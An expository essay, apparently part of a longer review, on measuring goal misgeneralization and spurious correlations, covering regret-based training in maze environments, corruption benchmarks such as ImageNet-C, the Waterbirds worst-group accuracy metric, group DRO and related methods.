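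The guarantee applies only if the adversary has access to the kinds of levels that occur in deployment and training gets close to the minimax optimum. An imperfect adversary weakens the bound in proportion to its shortfall. Hidden information can weaken it too. If two mazes look identical to the mouse but require opposite turns, no policy can do well in both, and some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once an agent reaches the regret bound in all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall, so the agent gets no training on other levels where it could still improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could address this.

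Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler method, in which the adversary picked the levels with the lowest return. In the cheese maze, for most training mixtures, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of the levels the program generated with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

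Regret does not show why an agent failed. A mouse that gets lost can have as much regret as one that heads for the corner. More practice on high-regret levels may help with either problem, so regret alone can be enough for training. A benchmark has to distinguish the two failures, so the team needed a second score for their test.

### Three mazes and two ways of training

Two of the environments are simplified versions of games from the 2021 experiments, and the third adapts the experiment that set color against shape.

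| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese at a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

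Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid of cells with randomly placed walls, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of grids of ones and zeros, one for the walls, one for the mouse, and so on. The classification in the table is approximate because a few levels with moved cheese have walls around the cheese, and in Keys and Chests it is sometimes efficient to collect several keys before opening a chest.

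Ordinary training, which the paper calls domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mixture. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and the team repeated training three to eight times per setting.

The regret-based methods start from the same mixtures but change which levels the agent trains on. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and favors those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also edits stored levels by changing walls or moving objects. In the main experiments, ACCEL could vary a distinguishing level it had found but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

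Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The team tried two ways of getting it. The first was to take the highest return achieved in that level so far during training, which works in any environment. The second was to solve the level exactly with an algorithm that uses the environment's rules, as a stand-in for better estimators than researchers now have. In Keys and Chests, the algorithm compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

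### How many distinguishing levels were enough

The team tested every trained agent on a batch of 256 distinguishing levels, some of which were unsolvable. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is unreachable in about 7% of the distinguishing levels the generator makes, so even a perfect mouse would average at most about 0.93. The agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels provide a more realistic ceiling.

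In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that largely prevented the failure in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three environments.

Even the 1% figure depends on how the team displayed the maze. Agents that saw the dish and the cheese in the same way would have had no reason to favor the dish, so the team showed the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. When they used a single grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding grids for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal. With these extra grids, the team deliberately introduced the inductive bias that Theorem 1 leaves out.

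Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, the failure gradually disappeared after the first 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should reduce ε. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

Regret-based training usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked with a 1% share, and some worked with less. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret avoided the failure in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In nearly every case, the methods selected a much higher share of distinguishing levels than the original mixture contained, as the theory predicts.

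The exception was Keys and Chests when the methods had to estimate the best possible return from experience. Neither method consistently favored distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by luck. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 2.9, but the agent's best return so far is 1 and it still earns 1. Its true regret is 1.9, but its estimated regret is 0, so the method gives the level no priority. ACCEL's edits seem to have worsened the problem by filling the store with variations of the wrong levels.

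The regret-based methods also failed when the training mixture had no levels that distinguished the two goals, because they had none to amplify. In that setting, they succeeded only when the team let ACCEL's edits change the feature that had been fixed, for instance by moving the cheese anywhere in the maze. As with CoinRun, extra variety helped only if it separated the two goals.

An average over 256 levels can also hide where an agent fails. For Cheese in the Corner, the team made 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and mapped each agent's return by position. Better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels increased the number of positions where agents succeeded, but some agents still failed at certain positions.

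### Ruling out plain incompetence

Low returns on the 256 levels could have meant that the agents were navigating badly. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured each agent's return on non-distinguishing levels and its proxy return (its score by the proxy goal) on the distinguishing ones.

In an invented example, two mice each reach the cheese in 20 of the 256 levels, so both have a return of about 0.08, ignoring discounting. The first mouse reaches the corner in 230 levels and the second in 15. Their proxy returns are therefore about 0.90 and 0.06, which distinguishes the mouse with the wrong goal from the one that navigates poorly.

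The three measurements support different conclusions in combination.

| Return, non-distinguishing levels | Return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralization |
| High | Low | Low | Skill lost under the shift, or some other goal |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

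The first column alone would not be enough, because a mouse that navigates well when the cheese is in the corner might become confused when it sees cheese anywhere else. But such a mouse would be unlikely to reach the corner reliably, since that also requires navigating an unfamiliar maze. High proxy return on the distinguishing levels is therefore evidence that the agent is still competent under the shift.

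The agents that scored poorly on the intended goal mostly fit the second row. In the two cheese environments, every training method produced high returns on non-distinguishing levels, and proxy return was high where ordinary training had failed. This is good evidence that the 10% and 1% thresholds mark a change of goal rather than a loss of skill.

High scores on both goals are harder to interpret. In Cheese in the Corner, the episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner, so it could visit the corner before fetching the cheese. A 30-step detour would reduce its return by only about 3%, so it would score well on both goals. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode, so the agent has to choose one.

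The check is weakest in Keys and Chests, where the team had difficulty defining a proxy reward and instead reported the average number of keys an agent carried. At most three keys are useful in the distinguishing levels, so an agent that carries more is probably overvaluing them. The average doesn't measure how much return the agent gave up to collect the extra keys. The baseline agents trained only on levels with many keys also did poorly in unfamiliar levels where keys were scarce.

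### What the test needs from its designers

The study meets all three requirements for detecting a wrong goal, but only in environments that the researchers built around a proxy they had already chosen. Regret-based training can be done without knowing the proxy, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whatever it is pursuing instead. But researchers must know the proxy to run the test, since they use it to classify the levels and calculate the proxy return.

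Training and testing also require the reward to be correct in the distinguishing levels, where mistakes may be most likely because designers may never have considered what they want in situations that rarely occur. In the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, the human engineer's labels are wrong on exactly the code that would reveal the agent's goal. An adversary that used those labels to calculate regret would select such cases and train the agent to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

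Finally, someone has to be able to generate the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned world models can already produce a wide range of situations, and that more capable systems should make better adversaries, which could find or construct the rare cases that distinguish the two goals. That is plausible for mazes and perhaps for robots in simulation. Where no such case is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches may be necessary, such as having the agent recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

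## Average accuracy under shift: can a classifier have a wrong goal?

If a mouse ignores the cheese, testers can check whether it reaches the corner instead. An image classifier only receives a picture and outputs a label, so it is less clear what pursuing the wrong goal would mean for it. This matters for the critique because much of the research on distribution shift concerns classifiers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes tests of average performance on shifted data as the backbone of empirical work on robustness.

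### Average error on corrupted images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned its validation photographs into a benchmark called ImageNet-C by adding 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Let E(s, c) be the share of photographs that a network mislabels under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the network with AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline:

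CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The benchmark's main score is the average of the 15 corruption errors. ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted photographs. On clean photographs it made 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so corruption reduced its advantage.

These scores are informative about capability robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich also hoped their benchmarks would encourage networks that do not rely on spurious correlations, but corrupting images is a weak test of that. Adding fog to a photograph of a cow in a pasture leaves the cow on the grass. A network that detects grass and one that detects cows will both output "cow" as long as the fog leaves both detectable. Noise may hide one cue more than another, but it rarely makes two cues indicate different labels.

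The corruptions are also more familiar to models than they used to be. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain blur and compression artifacts, so a high score may only mean that these were in the network's training data. They created six new distortions to replace the old ones and reported that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. That is impressive evidence of capability, but average accuracy on distorted images still doesn't show which cues the models use.

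### The same average from different errors

Suppose two classifiers sort photographs into cows and camels. In training, the cows always stood on grass and the camels on sand. The test set has 100 photographs, 20 of them with the backgrounds swapped. One classifier makes scattered mistakes, while the other labels every photograph by its background.

| Classifier | Correct, usual background (80 photographs) | Correct, swapped background (20 photographs) | Accuracy | Labels that match the background |
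|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Background | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |

The erratic classifier's labels match the background in the 64 ordinary photographs it gets right and the 4 swapped ones it gets wrong. Accuracy depends only on how many of the 100 photographs a classifier gets wrong, not on which ones. But if 20 errors fell at random among the 100 photographs, the chance of their landing on exactly the 20 swapped ones would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰.

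Benchmarks such as Waterbirds report accuracy on the swapped photographs separately, which would expose the difference here. But with only two labels, every wrong answer on a swapped photograph matches the background. A classifier that simply guessed on unusual combinations would get about half of them wrong and seem to be partly following the background. Testers could offer more labels, so that a guessing classifier's mistakes would be spread among them, or show the classifier an empty pasture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that might label a green hillside with no animals "a herd of grazing sheep".

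Averages can also hide differences between real networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters. They tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across copies. But on average, two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same categories.

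This disagreement doesn't show that any copy was following a rule, since erratic networks would disagree too. Testers can look for a rule using what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, which modify an input and check whether the output changes unexpectedly. For example, they could replace the grass behind a cow with sand. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures whether two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, are right and wrong on the same images more often than chance would predict. A high value suggests that they use similar strategies but doesn't identify those strategies.

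### Why a classifier might not have goals

Langosco and colleagues claim that capability failures and goal failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples. They argue that researchers can distinguish the two formally in reinforcement learning, because capability roughly corresponds to learning how the environment works and the goal to learning what it rewards. An agent can learn to jump over a pit without learning that it should fetch the coin. A cow classifier only has to produce the right label, so when it fails, it is hard to identify any skill it has retained.

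A classifier also takes no sequence of actions. When an agent clears a dozen obstacles and reaches the far end of a level, its behavior is hard to explain as an accident, but a single label of "camel" could come from almost anything. The objection that behavior cannot be split into a planner and a reward is especially serious for a classifier, because its behavior consists of one step.

I think these arguments show that goals are harder to identify in classifiers, but not that classifiers can't have them in the behavioral sense. The CoinRun agent had no memory and chose each move from the current image, much as a classifier chooses a label. Its moves revealed a goal because there were many of them and they fit a pattern, which can also be true of a classifier's labels. If a classifier calls every animal on sand a camel, it names animals badly but identifies the ground very well. We can therefore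 measure its competence by how well it identifies the ground, even when it gets the animals wrong.

### The cow on the beach

The well-known real example is less clear than this invented one. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger's five most confident tags included "cow", "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third cow, also by the water, the tags included "mammal" but not "cow".

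The tagger described the beach correctly but missed the animal. It may have learned to treat "cow" as a property of pastures, or it may have been bad at finding animals in unfamiliar places. Its correct description of the beach doesn't show that it put its skill to the wrong use, because naming the scene was part of its job. The case for a wrong goal would be much stronger if it had also reported a cow in an empty pasture.

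Beery and colleagues also measured the problem on a larger scale, using photographs from motion- or heat-triggered wildlife cameras. They trained a classifier to identify animals at 10 locations and tested it there and at 9 new locations in the same region. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they trained and tested a classifier on photographs cropped to the animal, the rates were 8.14% and 19.56%.

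Cropping halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably contributed to the errors. However, cropping also removes the need to find the animal, which would help at any location. Even with most of the background gone, the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. A rule such as "label the background" therefore seems unlikely to explain all the errors, and the share it did explain could not have been worked out from the original rise from 19% to 41%.

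### Image classifiers under the 2022 definition

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learned function from inputs to outputs. The outputs can be actions, as in reinforcement learning, or labels, as in classification, and the definition does not require a sequence of steps. Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and they reinterpret four classifiers from earlier research this way.

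| Intended goal | Suggested wrong goal | Reason for suspecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect skin tumors | Detect rulers | The classifier called lesions malignant more often when a ruler was in the picture |
| Detect pneumonia in X-rays | Identify the hospital | It predicted pneumonia more often for hospitals with sicker patients |
| Detect criminals from faces | Detect smiles | Critics suggested that the "non-criminals" in the data were smiling |
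| Tell wolves from huskies | Detect snow | It answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" otherwise |

Shah and colleagues do not endorse the research on criminality, and the wrong goal attributed to it is only a critic's suggestion. The evidence is strongest for the wolf classifier, where the snow rule accounted for the labels regardless of the other features. The researchers had deliberately used only pictures of wolves in snow. The pneumonia classifier is also a good candidate. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it could identify hospital systems with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it made reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. The influence of rulers on the tumor classifier is weaker evidence, because a feature can influence a network's labels without the labels reliably indicating where that feature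 is present.

For all four classifiers, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability as "image feature detection". The definition requires that the classifiers could have done their intended tasks after a little tuning, and this vague description doesn't show that. One could check by fine-tuning the wolf classifier on a few photographs of wolves without snow, but Shah and colleagues took the examples from the literature and did not test them this way.

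### The misclassified panda

Readers of *2-D Robustness* had argued about a similar case. One asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure, and another offered a classifier that had mislabeled a picture of a panda. The second reader argued that this had to be a capability failure because the system was only a classifier, with no internal optimizer. The first asked why it wasn't also an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

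Under the 2022 definitions, a system can have a wrong goal without an internal optimizer. But a classifier that misclassifies a panda has a wrong goal only if it is also doing something else competently.

The reader who had given the example of planning robots suggested a third diagnosis. To the extent that the panda was not a capability problem, this reader saw it as "Goodharting", in which a system does well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. Training rewards a classifier for predicting the labels, and fragile patterns that people would never use can help it do so. Training also gives it no incentive to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. On this view, the training objective is at fault, so the problem is closer to a misspecified reward than to goal misgeneralization.

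Langosco and colleagues likewise used adversarial examples to show why the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, asking whether such examples are bugs or features. The question alludes to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes the errors to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but are easily disrupted and make no sense to people. In one experiment, networks trained only on adversarial images with the wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered until another network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". The new networks still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes the reverse experiment, where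 removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate.

If the panda error came from such a feature, the classifier may have responded competently to a pattern that usually indicates another animal. That resembles a proxy goal, except that the pattern still helps predict the label in ordinary photographs. But this explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network. An error caused by a bug is much easier to describe as a capability failure. Accuracy on adversarial images counts both kinds of error in the same way, so we can't use it to answer the question that Langosco and colleagues asked.

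### Shortcuts, underspecification and goals

Geirhos and colleagues described much of this in 2020 without calling it a goal. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners, so the network could use location as well as shape or the number of white pixels. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between location and shape.

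That result shows that average accuracy can mislead. If stars and moons are equally common in every corner, a network that perfectly labels the corner instead of the shape will be right half the time, the same as one that guesses at random. Geirhos and colleagues recognized that the network that labels corners still generalizes, but wrote that it fails to do so "in the intended direction".

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. One of their examples is a model of an epidemic in which each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early data can determine only that rate. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30% of the population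 is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the best predictor in training has to use the misleading feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around lesions they suspect are cancerous, and these marks can contain information that the rest of the image lacks. More training on the same kind of images would only strengthen a classifier's reliance on the marks. In an underspecified case, a predictor that follows the intended rule would score just as well in training, and training with another random seed might produce it.

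The epidemic model with the wrong D makes a wrong forecast, but we wouldn't say it was pursuing a wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization also requires that the failing system still does some other task well, which neither underspecification nor a drop in accuracy establishes. One way to check for this is to score the same labels again as answers to a different question, such as "Is there snow?" or "Which hospital is this?"

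The word "goal" can make a simple correlation sound like an intention. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. The behavioral definition is consistent with this advice as long as "its goal is to detect snow" means only that snow predicts the classifier's labels.

The argument about danger is also weaker for classifiers. Langosco and colleagues worry that a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. A classifier's error on one image does not make the next image worse unless someone connects its labels to a system that acts. Systematic errors can still be more harmful than scattered ones. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's metal token, it will probably repeat its mistake on a second scan at the same hospital, while a classifier with scattered errors might get the second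 scan right.

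## Worst-group accuracy: Waterbirds and its successors

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to study classifiers that rely on a photograph's background instead of the object in it. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

### Four groups of birds

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is on water half the time. Bird type and background together define four groups, and *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022)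 lists their sizes:

| Group | Training photographs | Share of training | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

For a group g, let Acc(g) be the share of its test photographs that a classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values:

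worst-group accuracy = min Acc(g) over all groups g

Sagawa and colleagues also report an average accuracy. Unusual combinations are much more common in the test set than in training, so they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training photographs, p(g):

average accuracy = Σ p(g) × Acc(g)

A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify every bird in its usual setting and misclassify all the others. Its average accuracy would be 95% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

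Among the benchmarks of its period, Waterbirds comes closest to testing whether a classifier has the wrong goal, where "goal" is defined by behavior. Photographs of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land show which cue a classifier follows, because the bird indicates one label and the background indicates the other. These photographs make up 5% of the training set and half of the test set. The designers also identified the proxy in advance by dividing the data according to background. The dataset has no separate measure of competence, since a classifier can label the two majority groups correctly using either the bird or the background.

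### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute only about 1% of this average, so the network gains little by getting them right. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead tries to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest:

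minimize over θ: max L(g, θ) over all groups g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L(g, θ) for its average loss on the training photographs in group g. The method requires a group label for every training photograph but none in the test. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a training photograph and compute the network's loss on it.
2. Increase the weight of the photograph's group, by more if the loss is high.
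3. Rescale the weights of the four groups so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the photograph, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

A loss of ℓ multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises the weight by about 22% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. A group with high loss therefore gains influence until the network improves on it.

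This helps less if the network can memorize its training photographs. Once it labels all 4,795 correctly with almost no loss, no group's loss is much higher than the others', and the weights hardly matter. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization in two ways, by strongly penalizing large parameter values and by stopping after one pass through the data. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training photographs in the group and C is a constant, because networks memorize small groups more easily. This correction is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

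| Training settings | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

After one pass, the two methods have nearly the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracies differ by almost 80 percentage points. A benchmark that reported only the average would have ranked the ordinary network slightly higher. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training also ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% with the same training photographs, so the data alone did not determine how much a network relied on the background.

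### Scores below chance

A classifier that guesses between two labels will get about half of each group right. If a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land is far below 50%, guessing is a poor explanation, because it would not produce the wrong label so consistently. Reliance on the background is the obvious explanation, but other rules can produce the same low score. The table shows five invented classifiers, with all values in percent.

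| Classifier | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Worst group | Agreement with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always answers "landbird" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
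| Follows the bird half the time, the background otherwise | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The last column is the share of labels that match the background, averaged over the four groups. It corresponds to the proxy return in the 2025 grid-world study. Testers can compute it from the group accuracies, since every wrong answer about a bird in an unusual place matches the background:

agreement = ¼ × [Acc(landbird, land) + Acc(waterbird, water) + (1 − Acc(landbird, water)) + (1 − Acc(waterbird, land))]

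Three of the classifiers have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but only one of them consistently classifies by background. To infer that a classifier does this, testers should therefore look for accuracy well below 50% in both minority groups and high accuracy in both majority groups.

Scores near 50% are more ambiguous. The guessing classifier and the mixed one have the same worst-group accuracy, and the second score distinguishes them. But, as with the cows and camels, a classifier that guessed only on unusual combinations would have the same results as the mixed one. Small departures from 50% also mean little, because on 642 waterbirds a guessing classifier would usually score within 4 percentage points of 50%. The lowest of its four group scores would tend to fall slightly below 50%.

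The two published averages can rule out some explanations. One network scored 6.7% on its worst group after one pass of ordinary training. If, as is usual, that group was waterbirds on land, the network was not simply favoring the answer "landbird", because it would then have done badly on waterbirds on water too. That group makes up 22% of the weighted average, which was 93.8%, so the network must have labeled at least 76% of those birds correctly. It recognized most waterbirds on water and hardly any on land, which shows that the background strongly affected its answers. The two averages do not show whether it also mislabeled most landbirds on water.

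### The same birds on grey

A worst-group accuracy of 60% or 70% might reflect partial reliance on the background or trouble recognizing birds in unfamiliar scenes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on both the usual backgrounds and plain grey ones.

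| Training photographs | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with the usual 95% match and the one trained on grey backgrounds had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 73.8% and 75.2%, but probably for different reasons. The first could learn from thousands of examples that water goes with waterbirds. The second saw no such examples, so the scenery may have lowered its accuracy by making the birds harder to recognize. This explanation is uncertain because both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, where they could have learned some links between birds and places.

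Testing on grey backgrounds also provides the missing measure of competence. The network trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the birds got only 38.4% of its worst group right on the usual backgrounds but 94% on grey. It had learned to tell the birds apart, but its answers often depended more on the background than on the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues then corrected much of this by retraining only the last layer of a network on a small set of photographs in which the groups were equally common, a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). Its success comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' requirement that a network show the capability after a little tuning.

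However, removing a cue can create a new one. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half. The researchers blacked out the digit to see whether the network could use the picture. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network could have responded to the blank space as if it were a 1. So they also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features to check whether these contained enough information to identify the picture.

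### When the background always matches

In the standard training set, 240 photographs contradict the background rule. Without them, "label the bird" and "label the background" fit the training data equally well, as "get the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun. Three teams used ordinary training without these photographs, and their worst-group accuracies were quite different: 38.4% for Kirichenko and colleagues' network, an average of 34.31% for the networks in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, and 7.0% in Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Only the last figure is close to what a pure background rule would produce. Training settings may explain much of the difference, since they mattered so much in the original experiments.

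*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* also directly measures agreement with the background. It keeps the training photographs but changes the validation and test labels from the bird to the background. Ordinary training then scored 86.75% on average across the four groups and 72.90% in the worst. The networks' predictions therefore matched the background at least about 73% of the time in every group, so they identified at most about 27% of the birds in either minority group. Accuracy in both groups is well below chance, which is much stronger evidence of a background rule than one low score.

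Ordinary training averaged 69.83% when scored on birds and 86.75% when scored on backgrounds. When a bird appears in an unusual place, a classifier's answer can match the bird or the background but not both, so its two averages can add up to at most 150%. These add up to 156.58%, so they can't describe the same networks. The researchers probably kept different versions of the network because they used the validation labels to choose among them. If so, the validation labels helped determine which rule the final network followed, even though the training data favored neither.

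Lee and colleagues also tried group DRO on the perfectly matched data, which had no minority photographs for it to upweight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 7.0% to 47.1%, but average accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.6%, and a coin toss would score 50% on both. The network seems to have stopped relying on the background without learning to rely on the bird. This change raises worst-group accuracy even though the network has gone from having the wrong goal to being close to incompetent.

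### Worst groups in WILDS

Waterbirds uses artificial photographs and a single misleading cue. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten tasks with shifts that occur in practice. Some test a system in entirely new places. One, for example, trains a tumor classifier on tissue from several hospitals and tests it on tissue from another. For such shifts, researchers usually report average performance.

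In other tasks, the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and researchers usually measure performance on the worst group. In CivilComments, a system judges whether online comments are toxic, and the groups are comments about particular demographics. In FMoW, a system identifies land use in satellite images. The test images come from later years than the training images, and the score is accuracy in the worst region. In one example from Koh and colleagues, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. The tasks on poverty mapping, product reviews and code completion also combine new domains with changing proportions.

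Koh and colleagues' grouping of satellite images by region shows where the classifier does badly, but it doesn't identify a rule that would predict the wrong answers. A waterbird on land shows whether a classifier is relying on the bird or the background, whereas an African satellite image doesn't separate two specific rules in this way. The classifier might be misled by features that indicate one land use in America and another in Africa, or it might have been trained on too few images of African buildings. To find out, testers would need to propose a specific rule and check how many of the errors fit it.

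This would be easier in CivilComments. Testers who suspect that a system treats any mention of a certain group as toxic could count how often it flags harmless comments that mention the group. Because the task has only two labels, accuracy far below 50% on those comments would support the suspicion.

### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes one of several methods that avoid this requirement. A first network is trained normally, and a second is then trained with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. If the first network has learned the background rule, many of these examples will be birds in unusual places.

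However, researchers still tend to use group labels to choose the methods' settings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that all the methods they reviewed rely on a validation set with many minority examples. In Waterbirds, the validation set has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that this gives researchers information about the test. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the validation set to make comparisons more stable, and warned that choosing settings could be harder in practice.

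Lee and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies for methods whose settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy with those for the same methods when settings were chosen by average accuracy. Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, about what Sagawa and colleagues had achieved with ordinary training. Two other methods fell by about 14 and 34 percentage points. Much of the apparent success of training without group labels therefore depended on using those labels to choose the settings.

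Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, searches for alternative rules by giving one network two output layers, called heads, and training both to label the training data correctly. It also encourages the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabeled photographs from the new conditions, so one might follow the bird and the other the background. A person labels the 16 photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the more accurate head. On the perfectly matched version of Waterbirds, DivDis achieved a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 7.0% for ordinary training and 26.5% for Just Train Twice.

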